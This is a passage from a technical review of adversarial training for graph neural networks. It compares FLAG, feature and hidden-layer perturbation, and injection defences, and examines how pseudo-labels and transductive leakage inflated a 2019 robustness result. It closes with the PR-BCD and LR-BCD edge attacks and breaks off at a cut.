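3. Store the weight gradient, and move each noise value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. After three rounds of steps 2 and 3, update the weights once with the average of the stored gradients.

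With M rounds, learning rate τ and features X, the weight update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta,\,X+\delta^{(t)},\,y\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta L\big)$$

Suppose α is 0.01, one feature's noise starts at 0.004, and the loss always rises with that feature. The model then trains on noise of 0.004, 0.014 and 0.024. Ordinary PGD would use the first two values only to find the third, and would need another pass to train on it. FLAG uses every pass for training, and trains the model on weak noise as well as strong.

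An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, also reuses gradients, but it updates the weights after every step. It therefore computes noise against the old weights and applies it to the new ones, for which the noise may no longer be the worst case. FLAG avoids this by updating the weights only at the end of the round.

FLAG also drops the projection. Kong and colleagues point out that nobody has established a threshold for an imperceptible change to a node feature, so any limit would be a guess. The noise still cannot exceed the step size times the number of steps.

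For node classification, the method uses a larger step size for unlabelled nodes than for labelled ones. A neighbour's influence on a labelled node shrinks with distance, so noise on distant neighbours should do less harm. The larger step helped more on a dataset with labels for 8% of its nodes than on one with labels for 54%. Kong and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the method's assumption that most neighbours of a labelled node are unlabelled, which holds when labels are rare.

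### Clean accuracy by architecture

The experiments use the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large public datasets. The nodes in ogbn-products are products, linked when customers buy them together, and the nodes in ogbn-arxiv are computer-science papers, linked by citations. The setting is transductive. Each result is a mean over ten runs, and most baselines come from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

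| Architecture | ogbn-products, ordinary → FLAG | ogbn-arxiv, ordinary → FLAG |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | 71.74% → 72.04% |
| GraphSAGE (samples some of each node's neighbours) | 78.70% → 79.36% | 71.49% → 72.19% |
| GAT (learns a weight for each neighbour) | 79.45% → 81.76% | 73.65% → 73.71% |
| DeeperGCN (many more layers) | 80.98% → 81.93% | 71.92% → 72.14% |
| Plain network that ignores edges | 61.06% → 62.41% | 55.50% → 56.02% |

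GAT gained 2.31 points on products, well beyond its run-to-run spread of about half a point, but only 0.06 on the papers. Results for classifying whole graphs were also uneven. On ogbg-ppa, a set of protein networks, GCN's accuracy stayed at 68.4%, while that of a GIN (another common architecture) with an extra node linked to all the others rose from 70.37% to 72.45%.

Adversarial training also lowered some scores. GraphSAGE trained on clusters of the graph, rather than on sampled neighbours, fell from 78.97% to 78.60% on products. On ogbn-proteins, where the score is ROC-AUC (how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones), GCN lost 0.80 points and GraphSAGE lost 1.11. That dataset has no node features, so these two models used averages of edge features instead. DeeperGCN used sums and gained 0.16 points.

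Like FLAG, eight-step PGD on the features can improve accuracy. For GAT on products, it reached 80.96%, against 79.45% with ordinary training and 79.42% with "free" training. A version of FLAG with fewer epochs reached 80.64% in 91 minutes, while ordinary training took 88. So FLAG can improve accuracy with little extra computing time, although more time increases the gain.

### Why noise can raise clean accuracy

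For small noise, the loss is roughly a straight line in each feature. If every feature xⱼ can move by at most ε, the worst-case loss is then about

$$L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Adversarial training thus minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how strongly the loss depends on the features. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which favours simpler models to reduce overfitting. A GNN with few labels can memorise its labelled papers by putting large weights on rare words in them. The penalty discourages these weights, which help little in classifying other papers.

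The gains are mostly larger on products, the dataset with scarcer labels, which fits this account. Kong and colleagues put more emphasis on the type of feature. They conjecture that adversarial noise helps when features are discrete, such as a 0 or 1 for whether a word occurs, and hurts when they are continuous, as in photographs. In their test on Cora, a one-step feature attack during training improved a GCN on the original binary features, but began to hurt it as they added more random noise to the features. The conjecture makes some sense, because no real paper has a word count of 0.02, so a model loses nothing by ignoring such differences.

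The conjecture fits the FLAG paper's main results less well, because FLAG also improved accuracy on two datasets with continuous features. The paper describes the product features as binary word indicators, but the benchmark compresses them into continuous values before supplying them. The ogbn-arxiv features are averages of word embeddings, which are also continuous. The paper acknowledges that its analysis lacks a theoretical justification.

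### Feature training against edge changes

*GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) tested whether noise on features protects a model against changes to edges. The experiment used GraphSAGE on Reddit, a network of 232,965 posts with 11.6 million links, in the inductive setting with 65% of the nodes for training. The attacker had full access to the model and targeted groups of 128 nodes. The largest budget, 300 edges, is under 0.003% of the links but allows more than two changes per target.

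| Edges changed | Ordinary training | Trained on features | Trained on edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 94.2% | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| 50 | 80.0% | 84.1% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 69.5% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| 150 | 56.9% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| 200 | 47.8% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| 300 | 35.3% | 68.0% | 69.7% |

Training on perturbed features protected the model about as well as training on perturbed edges, but it reduced clean accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 2.3 for edges. Wang and colleagues were interested in it mainly because it requires less computation.

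Feature training gave much weaker protection on Cora. The attacker changed 100 edges to mislead a group of 100 nodes, and an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 40.8%. Robust accuracy was about 51% with feature training and 69.2% with edge training, which had a clean accuracy of 84.9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the type of feature matters, since Reddit's features are continuous and Cora's are binary. Their edge method also uses self-training, which may account for part of its advantage.

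They also offer a mathematical reason why feature training should carry over to edges. Leave out the nonlinear function in a two-layer GCN, write Â for the normalised adjacency matrix, and let E be the attacker's change to it. Feature noise δ has the same effect as E if

$$\hat{A}^2(X+\delta)=(\hat{A}+E)^2X,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=\hat{A}^{-2}(\hat{A}+E)^2X-X$$

From this they conclude that feature noise covers every small edge change, but Â may have no inverse, and δ is not guaranteed to be small. Both problems appear in the three-node graph from the first section. Before the attack, nodes 1 and 2 average the same two features, so their scores are equal whatever those features are. The added edge changes their scores to −0.48 and 0.91, which no feature noise on the original graph can reproduce. Even matching only node 1's score would require lowering two features of size 1 by a total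 of about 3, far more than training on faint noise would cover.

Another of their experiments varied the mix of altered and unaltered nodes in each round of edge training on Cora. The results appear to be robust accuracies, since the best one matches the 69.2% above.

| | 100 clean nodes | 200 clean | 300 clean | 400 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adversarial nodes | 63.4% | 69.2% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
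| 200 adversarial nodes | 52.2% | 54.0% | 55.5% | 55.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that too large a share of adversarial examples lowers accuracy in general, including robust accuracy. The share alone can't explain the results, because two clean nodes per adversarial node gave 69.2% in one case and 55.0% in the other. The number of nodes under attack seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these mixtures, so the experiment doesn't show whether using fewer adversarial examples would have reduced the loss of accuracy on unaltered graphs.

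### Training against injected nodes

*Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modification attacks, which add or remove edges, from injection attacks, which add new nodes. An injected node is like a fake account. The attacker chooses its features and links it to real nodes, but cannot change the existing nodes or the edges between them. Because the attacker can vary the injected node's features freely, gradient methods work on them directly.

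Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, built a node injection attack into training. After a short warm-up on the original graph, each iteration injects fake nodes and takes ten gradient steps on their features to raise the loss on the real training nodes. The model then trains on the enlarged graph, and the next iteration starts a new attack. Each attack injects 20 nodes with up to 20 edges each on Cora, and 500 nodes with up to 200 edges each on Reddit.

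The inductive test uses five attacks, one of them random, and three times as many fake nodes as training. The attackers optimise against a separate GCN and transfer the result, so the attacks are not adaptive and the robust accuracies are probably too high.

The published leaderboards list only the ten most robust models per dataset. In seven cases the same architecture appears both with and without adversarial training. RobustGCN is a GCN variant that represents each node by a mean and a variance, and TAGCN learns separate filters for neighbours at different distances.

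| Dataset and architecture | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Lowest accuracy under the five attacks, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, RobustGCN | 84.8% → 86.1% | 74.6% → 84.4% |
| Citeseer, RobustGCN | 73.2% → 75.0% | 54.9% → 71.3% |
| Aminer, RobustGCN | 65.9% → 65.8% | 62.0% → 63.6% |
| Aminer, GAT | 68.0% → 67.9% | 56.6% → 67.7% |
| Reddit, TAGCN | 95.4% → 96.8% | 91.8% → 93.1% |
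| Reddit, GraphSAGE | 95.2% → 90.5% | 86.0% → 90.2% |
| Flickr, GraphSAGE | 50.8% → 50.5% | 43.3% → 43.1% |

GAT on Aminer, a large citation network, gained 11.1 points of robust accuracy with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. RobustGCN on Cora and Citeseer improved in both robust and clean accuracy. Some of the small clean gains may be due to chance, because the attacks were repeated but the training was not, and 1.2 points on Cora is only about ten test nodes. Reporting only the top ten models also makes the defence look better, since a model that adversarial training had badly damaged would not have ranked among them.

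GraphSAGE did much worse. On Reddit, the defence lowered its clean accuracy by 4.7 points. It improved accuracy against TDGIA, the strongest attack there, but the ordinary model was more accurate against each of the other four. On Flickr, the defence did not raise the lowest score.

On Reddit, adversarial training made TAGCN more vulnerable to TDGIA on the least-connected nodes, which its overall result does not show. Among the third of test nodes with the fewest links, the attack lowered accuracy to 78.8% for the ordinary model and 70.2% for the adversarially trained one, although the latter had higher clean accuracy on those nodes.

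All five datasets in this benchmark have continuous features, so clean accuracy should have fallen in every case if Kong and colleagues' conjecture extended to injected nodes. It fell substantially in only one of seven cases. GraphSAGE on Reddit also had the large loss in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while TAGCN gained accuracy on the same data, so the effect evidently depends partly on the architecture.

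### Perturbing hidden layers

*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PerturbEmbedding, a method that adds a bounded perturbation to the hidden embeddings, the values a layer computes for each node. One version uses random noise. The other trains a second network, in alternation with the GNN, to produce noise that raises the GNN's loss.

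The case for perturbing hidden layers is better than the one for feature noise. In the first layer, changing A to A + E turns AXW into AXW + EXW, so every edge change equals some perturbation of that layer's output, and the argument needs no inverse. Yang and colleagues call edge, feature and weight perturbations special cases of their method. However, an edge change can shift the output far more than faint noise would. In the three-node graph, the added edge shifts the three outputs by −1.48, −0.09 and +1.91. An altered edge also acts again in the second layer. The method is meant for every hidden layer, but the GCN and GAT experiments perturb only the first layer's output. In LINKX, which processes features and edges separately before combining them, every hidden layer gets noise.

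Yang and colleagues compared clean accuracy on seven datasets, with roughly half or more of the nodes labelled for training and five runs for each accuracy figure. The GCN results include FLAG and the 2019 method that applies PGD to edges.

| Dataset | Ordinary GCN | Random hidden noise | Adversarial hidden noise | FLAG | PGD on edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.3% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 87.8% |
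| Citeseer | 76.7% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| PubMed | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Film | 29.1% | 30.3% | 29.4% | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Chameleon | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.5% | 59.7% |
| Squirrel | 50.7% | 51.1% | 56.5% | 50.1% | 39.0% |
| Penn94 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 82.7% | out of memory | 72.4% |

Adversarial hidden noise raised mean clean accuracy in all 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, by an average of 1.9 points for GCN, 0.9 for GAT and 1.3 for LINKX. Many of the individual gains are smaller than the spread between runs, but gains in all 21 combinations are unlikely to be due to chance.

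Random noise did just as well as adversarial noise, beating it in 11 of the 21 combinations, and it also improved on ordinary training in all 21. If noise that ignores the loss helps as much as noise designed to raise it, most of the benefit must come from regularisation rather than from the search for a worst case. The label counts also show that a gain doesn't require scarce labels, though scarcity may make it larger.

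The last column of the table is more relevant to how structural robustness affects clean accuracy. PGD on edges did not reduce accuracy on the three citation networks, but it reduced accuracy by 4.9 points on Chameleon, 9.7 on Penn94 and 11.7 on Squirrel. In these last three graphs, linked nodes often belong to different classes. Yang and colleagues do not give the training budget for this baseline, and their own edge perturbation, which only deletes edges, raised accuracy on all three. The loss may therefore come from added edges or a poorly chosen budget. Still, results from Cora and Citeseer alone could make edge training look less harmful to clean accuracy than it is.

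To test structural attacks, Yang and colleagues altered 5% of the edges in Cora, Citeseer and Chameleon with PGD and with Metattack, an attack designed for training time. They report better robustness than with ordinary training, but only in charts without printed values. They describe the attacks as changes to the datasets, which suggests that every model faced the same altered graph. If so, the attacks were not adaptive, and the results are weak evidence of robustness.

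The gains in clean accuracy from feature and hidden noise are therefore weak evidence against a trade-off between clean accuracy and structural robustness. FLAG improved even a network that ignores edges, which structural attacks cannot affect. RobustGCN's results on Cora and Citeseer come closest to a counterexample, but those tests used fake nodes and transferred attacks, not changes to existing edges. On Reddit, where the attacker had full access to the model and its edges, feature training lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points.

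## Retesting the 2019 result: memorised graphs and pseudo-labels

The 2019 experiment by Xu and colleagues remains the main evidence that a GNN can learn to resist edge changes without losing clean accuracy. It has two possible flaws. The training graph contained the test papers and their unaltered links, and the training procedure appears to have used predicted labels for those papers. Either could raise robust accuracy even if the attacks used in training did not help.

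### Why a large test of defences left adversarial training out

In a 2022 conference paper, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested GNN defences under adaptive attacks. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. Most of the seven gave little or no improvement over an undefended GCN, and some did worse. The "robust training" category contained ten works, including the 2019 paper and its 2020 follow-up, but none of the ten was tested.

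Two of their three reasons for this involve training-time attacks. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes near the original graph. If an attacker has already tampered with that graph, training makes the model stable around the tampered version, which could reinforce the attack. A proper adaptive attack would also take a lot of computation, because the attacker has to compute gradients through a whole training run that itself includes many attacks.

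Only the third reason bears on the 2019 result, which is about test-time attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues called adversarial training against edge changes an unsolved question. They wrote that its gains so far came from "additional and orthogonal tricks such as self-training", citing the 2019 paper. They gave no experiment to support this and said the subject needed its own paper. Gosch and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, published one in 2023.

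### A saved copy of the graph is a perfect defence

Gosch and colleagues start with the transductive setting, in which the defender has the whole unaltered graph before the attacker acts. The defender can therefore save a copy and add a preprocessing step that replaces any altered graph with it. The predictions then stay the same even if the attacker changes every edge.

To put this in symbols, let R(f) be the number of test nodes that a GNN f misclassifies on the original graph G. Let R_adv(f) be the largest number it misclassifies on any graph in the permitted set ℬ(G). With T for the set of test nodes,

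$$R(f)=\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(G)_i\neq y_i\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\;\sum_{i\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{G})_i\neq y_i\big]$$

The symbol **1** counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Now let f̃ be the same GNN with the preprocessing step in front, so that f̃(G̃) = f(G) for every altered graph G̃. The first proposition follows immediately:

$$R(f)=R(\tilde{f})=R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f})$$

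The modified model makes exactly as many errors under attack as the original model does when there is no attack. In the three-node graph from the first section, node 1 would keep its score of 1.00 after the attacker linked it to node 3.

The second proposition states that adversarial training cannot do better than this. An attacker is always free to change nothing, so the permitted set includes the original graph. The worst case is then at least as bad as the original, which means R(f) ≤ R_adv(f) for every model. Suppose ordinary training finds the parameters θ* with the fewest errors on the original graph. With the saved copy in front, that model satisfies

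$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*})=\min_{\theta}R(f_\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta}R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the best result adversarial training could reach, and ordinary training with a saved copy of the graph does at least as well. In practice nobody can be sure of finding a neural network's best parameters, but the first proposition holds for any trained model, good or bad.

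In the 2019 results for Cora, adversarial training fell well short of this trivial solution. Against a 5% attack, the adversarially trained GCN had 78.0% robust accuracy, while an ordinary GCN using a saved copy of the graph would have had 81.8%. The ordinary GCN would also have had 81.8% against a 20% attack, where the best adversarially trained model had 66.5%.

Nobody would deploy this as a defence, because if the defender has the clean graph and no new nodes will arrive, it is simpler to record all the predictions before the attack. But the propositions limit what a transductive experiment can show about whether robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy. In work on images, Tsipras and colleagues constructed data for which no classifier is both accurate and robust, but no such data exist in the transductive setting, because the saved copy always makes a model as robust as it is accurate.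 Avoiding a loss of clean accuracy is therefore possible there for every graph at every budget, and any loss found in an experiment is due to the architecture or the training method rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

### Why this fails for new nodes

In the inductive setting, new nodes join the graph between training and the attack. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(G',y')}\left[\;\max_{\tilde{G}'\in\mathcal{B}(G')}\;\sum_{i\in I}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{G}')_i\neq y'_i\big]\right]$$

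where G′ is the training graph after it has grown, y′ holds its labels and I is the set of new nodes. The expectation 𝔼 averages over the different ways in which the graph might grow.

A saved copy of the old graph contains nothing about a new node. Suppose a new user joins a social network with five links, one of which an attacker added. Classifying the user by features alone discards the attacker's link but also the four genuine ones. Keeping all five lets the attacker's link affect the prediction. The model then has to learn how much weight to give links in general, and giving them less may reduce its clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues conclude that neither proposition holds in this setting.

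Memorising the graph would still help a little in a network that only grows, because the defender could undo any change between two old nodes, leaving only the edges of new nodes open to attack. But the inductive setting also includes networks whose existing links change, which makes the saved copy out of date, and cases where the test graph is entirely new.

### How pseudo-labels bring the clean graph into training

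No early experiment saved a copy of the graph in this way. According to Gosch and colleagues, self-training had a similar effect. It is an established way of making a few labels go further, and it has three steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way on the labelled nodes.
2. Use it to predict a label for every unlabelled node. These predictions are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second model from scratch on all the nodes, using true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

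Combined with adversarial training, the objective for a graph with n nodes, of which the first m have labels, is

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\tilde{G}\in\mathcal{B}(G)}\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big)\right\}$$

f_θ′ is the first model and f_θ the second. In the second sum, the second model takes the altered graph G̃ as input, but its target is what the first model predicted from the original graph G. In the transductive setting, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. The second model is therefore trained on the test nodes, and learns to give each one the label the first model predicted for it without an attack.

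Training never uses the true test labels, but the pseudo-labels leak information about the clean graph, because the first model, an ordinary GCN, used each test paper's real citations to predict its label. If the second model fit these pseudo-labels perfectly, it would give every test paper the first model's label whatever the attacker did. On Cora, its robust accuracy would then be about 82%, the ordinary GCN's clean accuracy. This would have the same effect as saving the clean graph, except that the model's weights would store the predictions instead.

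The 2019 paper does not describe its training as self-training, but its formulas seem to require something of the kind. The attack and the weight update share one loss,

$$f(s,W)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{V}}f_i\big(s,W;A,\{x_i\},y_i\big)$$

where 𝒱 is the set of all nodes, W holds the model's weights and s the edge changes. Xu and colleagues had only 140 known labels on Cora, so the rest had to come from somewhere. The section on robust training doesn't give a source, and predicted labels come up only in the description of the attack comparison.

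The released code also suggests that the 2019 models were trained on pseudo-labels, because the instructions from Xu and colleagues make robust training depend on the file of predicted labels that *train.py* saves. The published algorithm uses the same loss to choose the edge changes and to update the weights, so even if the file was meant for the attack, its labels would also be used to update the weights. Gosch and colleagues likewise state that both the 2019 and 2020 papers applied self-training.

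Self-training also offers a simple explanation for the unchanged clean accuracy at a 5% budget. A model that learns to copy an ordinary model's predictions should be about as accurate as that model, as the robust and ordinary GCNs were in the 2019 results, where their clean accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points on either dataset.

### Testing the two ingredients separately

If only the robust GCN of 2019 learned from pseudo-labels, comparing it with the ordinary GCN mixed the effects of pseudo-labels and adversarial training. To separate them, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora in four ways, still in the transductive setting. Adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. They present the accuracies in a chart, and this report summarises their written description of the result.

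| Training | Labels used | Graph used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True labels only | Original | Baseline |
| Adversarial only | True labels only | Altered at each step | Can fall below the baseline |
| Self-training only | True and pseudo-labels | Original | Most of the total gain |
| Both | True and pseudo-labels | Altered at each step | Slightly higher than self-training only |

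Most of the protection thus came from a method that involves no attack. Gosch and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, with a 5% training budget, and on Citeseer.

The researchers were surprised that adversarial training alone could reduce robustness, and they don't explain it. One possible reason is the small number of labels. With 20 labelled papers per class, the attack raises the loss at only 140 nodes, so the model learns to resist changes that hurt those papers. An attack on the test papers may rely on quite different edges. Pseudo-labels extend the training to the whole graph.

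Self-training also helps for reasons other than leakage. When Gosch and colleagues removed the test papers from the training graph, self-training still raised a GCN's robust accuracy on Cora from 59.1% to 62.3% against a 10% PR-BCD attack. No information about the test papers could leak in that experiment, so the pseudo-labels themselves must have helped. This is plausible because Cora has few true labels.

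The four-way comparison changes parts of the 2019 experiment. Gosch and colleagues gave their GCN 64 hidden units instead of 32, stopped training once the model no longer improved on attacked validation nodes, and used a loss based on the margin between classes instead of cross-entropy. These changes mostly bring the method up to date, but the original training loop might have behaved differently.

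The 2019 results by budget suggest that the altered graphs contributed something, at least in determining how large an attack each model could withstand. All four robust models in that experiment presumably learned from the same kind of pseudo-labels, so self-training should have helped them about equally. Yet against a 20% attack on Cora, the model trained at 5% did barely better than the ordinary one, while the model trained at 20% was 6.6 points ahead of it. Self-training cannot easily explain such a gap between two models that both used it. The gain that Gosch and colleagues attribute to self-training is also hard to find in the model trained at 5%.

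### A model that is robust because it ignores the edges

Gosch and colleagues then looked for a model that could reach the perfect robustness described in their propositions through training alone. They used GPRGNN, a learnable-diffusion model, which learns how much weight to give a node's own features and those of its neighbours at each distance. They trained it on pseudo-labels with a PGD budget of 100%, which allows as many changes as the graph has edges, enough to delete every edge. The table gives its accuracy under an attack with the same budget. Cora-ML is another citation network.

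| Dataset | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100% | PR-BCD, 100% | Greedy, one edge at a time, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% |

PGD lowered GPRGNN's accuracy on Cora by 0.3 points, and the most damaging attack lowered it by 1.4. In 2019, a PGD attack with one-twentieth of this budget lowered the adversarially trained GCN's accuracy by 3.9 points. Judged only by clean and robust accuracy, GPRGNN would appear to solve the whole problem.

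Gosch and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. GPRGNN can put nearly all its weight on each node's own features and so behave like a plain network that ignores edges. Ignoring edges would normally lower accuracy, because citations carry a lot of information. In the FLAG experiments on ogbn-arxiv, for instance, the plain network was 16 points less accurate than the GCN. Here the second model does not need the citations because the first model already used them to produce the pseudo-labels. The second model only has to memorise which label goes with which set of words.

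A paper's words may fit two classes equally well while nearly all its citations lead to one of them. The first model uses the citations to choose that class. The second model learns to associate the paper's particular words with that class, so an attacker can then rewire the citations without changing the prediction. But for a new paper with similarly ambiguous words, the second model has no memorised class and has learned not to use the citations.

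A GCN cannot learn to disregard the edges in this way, because its convolution always mixes in the neighbours by a fixed rule. When Gosch and colleagues trained one with the same pseudo-labels and 100% budget, its accuracy fell rapidly as the attack grew. This may also be why clean accuracy declined in 2019 as the training budget rose, since the GCN had to give the same answers on ever more distorted graphs. If so, the loss of 3.2 points at the 20% budget reflects the limits of that architecture. GPRGNN, which can disregard the edges, still had 82.0% clean accuracy after training at a 100% budget.

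The GPRGNN result also shows a gap in the usual advice on testing defences. Adaptive attacks can reveal weaknesses that standard attacks miss, but GPRGNN has no such weakness on these nodes because it resists changes to their edges. A stronger attack would therefore not have uncovered the problem, but adding unseen nodes to the test would have.

### What remains of the 2019 result

The 2019 measurements still hold for graphs whose nodes were all known in advance, but the explanation for them has changed. Xu and colleagues credited adversarial training, while the four-way comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from pseudo-labels. The results by budget are the best evidence that the attack inside the training loop also contributed.

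The abstract's statement that robustness did not reduce clean accuracy is now much less informative, even for the 5% budget at which it was true. It applies to a setting in which robustness need not reduce accuracy, and to a model that was probably trained to copy an ordinary model's predictions. It does not show how much the same protection would reduce clean accuracy on nodes the model has never seen.

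None of this affects the PGD attack on edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues built their adaptive attacks partly on it, and Gosch and colleagues used it to expose the flaw in the defence.

The criticism applies to all eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs that Gosch and colleagues list, since all of them used the transductive setting. The list omits the inductive experiment by Wang and colleagues on Reddit, also from 2019. In that experiment, robust accuracy rose by a large amount while clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and memorising the training graph could not have produced the gain in robust accuracy.

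## Five architectures tested on unseen nodes, 2023

After critically analysing the 2019 result, Gosch and colleagues redesigned adversarial training for nodes unseen during training. They used stronger attacks, added a limit on the changes at each node, and tested five architectures. They conclude that adversarial training defends effectively against edge changes and that the added robustness need not lower clean accuracy. Their results support this fairly well for one architecture, GPRGNN, on small citation networks. However, much of the main reported gain comes from self-training, and clean accuracy clearly fell on the largest graph.

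### The inductive test

For most datasets, Gosch and colleagues draw 20 labelled nodes per class for training, another 20 per class for validation, and 10% of all nodes for testing. The validation and test nodes stay out of the training graph. The remaining nodes are in the training graph without labels, and self-training gives them pseudo-labels. Because no test node receives a pseudo-label, the earlier leakage cannot occur.

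The budget depends on the nodes under attack. If 𝒜 is the set of attacked nodes and node u has dᵤ edges, the attacker may make

$$\Delta=\Big\lfloor \varepsilon\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u\in\mathcal{A}}d_u\Big\rfloor$$

changes. For 250 test papers with four links each, a 25% budget allows 125 changes, or one for every two papers. The 2019 experiments counted a percentage of all edges in the graph, and their 5% budget on Cora gave 271 changes against 1,000 test papers. That is roughly equivalent to a 14% budget here.

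After ten warm-up epochs on the unaltered graph, adversarial training uses a 20% budget and 20 attack steps per update. Training stops once the loss on attacked validation nodes has not improved for 200 epochs. The test is an adaptive attack of up to 500 steps on the finished model. Each result is an average over three random splits.

### PR-BCD: a random block of edges at a time

The 2019 attack needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), from Geisler and colleagues, needs gradients only for a random block of pairs:

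1. Draw a block of node pairs at random, and set the change at each to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the fractional changes in the block.
3. Project the result onto the budget, with the same subtraction and clipping as in the 2019 attack.
4. Keep the pairs that still have a positive value, replace the rest with new random pairs, and return to step 2. If more than half are positive, replace the lower-valued half of the block.

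After 400 rounds the attack stops replacing pairs and refines the best block for another 100. It then draws whole edges at random, as the 2019 attack does.

The block holds 500,000 node pairs, which is about one in seven of all pairs on Cora and one in 390 on PubMed. Most pairs on a large graph never enter the search, but Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs PR-BCD did about as well as the full attack over a wide range of block sizes. The attacker does not need to find one particular set of edges, because many different sets can do similar damage.

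The attack maximises a loss based on the margin between classes:

$$\ell=\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y\Big)$$

Here z_c is the model's raw score for class c and y is the label. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens on both sides. A node whose label leads by 2 gets only 7% of the weight of a node on the boundary, so the attack concentrates on predictions that are close to flipping. It also gives little weight to nodes that are already clearly wrong, whereas cross-entropy gives them too much.

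PR-BCD appears to be much stronger than the 2019 attack. With a 10% budget, it lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora from 79.9% to 59.1%. The 2019 attack made somewhat more changes per test paper and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 72.0%. The learning settings differ, so the attack may not account for the whole gap.

### LR-BCD: a limit at each node

PR-BCD can place its edge changes anywhere in the graph. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, and Gosch and colleagues found that most of the nodes PR-BCD successfully attacked there had more changes than original edges. That many changes may alter which class a paper belongs to. Their new attack, locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), therefore limits the changes at each node to half its number of edges, rounded down.

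| Edges at the node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes allowed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Each edge change counts toward the budgets of both nodes it connects. In the three-node graph from the first section, nodes 1 and 2 have one edge each and node 3 has none, so all three budgets are zero. These budgets would rule out the added edge that moved node 1 to the wrong class.

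The rule gives nodes some protection whatever the model does. The attacker cannot add or delete an edge at a node with a single link. At any other node, the attacker can at worst add half as many neighbours as the node already had, so the original neighbours still make up at least two thirds of the total. A prediction can still change indirectly, since a paper with one link may cite a paper with ten, and the attacker may alter five of those ten links. Part of the higher accuracy under LR-BCD comes from the rule rather than the defence, so LR-BCD results should be compared only with each other.

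Finding the closest permitted vector becomes hard once every node has its own budget, so LR-BCD uses a greedy shortcut. It sorts the candidate changes by value and accepts each one that fits within the overall budget and the local budgets of both nodes involved. The example below shows the final stage, when every change uses one whole unit of budget. The overall budget is 2, and nodes A, B, C and D have 3, 4, 2 and 1 edges, which gives them local budgets of 1, 2, 1 and 0.

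| Candidate | Value | Decision | Remaining budgets (A, B, C, D; overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 0.95 | Reject, because D allows no change | 1, 2, 1, 0; 2 |
| A–B | 0.90 | Accept | 0, 1, 1, 0; 1 |
| A–C | 0.80 | Reject, because A has no budget left | 0, 1, 1, 0; 1 |
| B–C | 0.60 | Accept | 0, 0, 0, 0; 0 |

Without local limits, the same procedure would have chosen A–D and A–B. During the search, the candidates use up fractional amounts of budget instead.

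Gosch and colleagues ran LR-BCD on Cora-ML with unlimited local budgets to check whether the shortcut weakens the attack. LR-BCD reduced accuracy about as much as PR-BCD did. With local limits, it reduced accuracy less, as expected, but still substantially.

### Fixed and learned neighbour weights

The five architectures differ in how flexibly they can weight a node's neighbours. GCN and APPNP both use fixed weights, but APPNP draws on more distant nodes. It first computes class scores from each node's own features, then mixes in the scores of nodes up to ten steps away. With the settings used here, 10% of the weight goes to the node's own scores, 9% to the result after one step, and so on down to 4% after nine, with the remaining 35% going to the result after ten. GAT learns to compute each neighbour's weight from the features of the two nodes, so it can in principle give a suspicious neighbour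 less weight.

GPRGNN has the same structure as APPNP but learns the weight of each step. Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, with the formula

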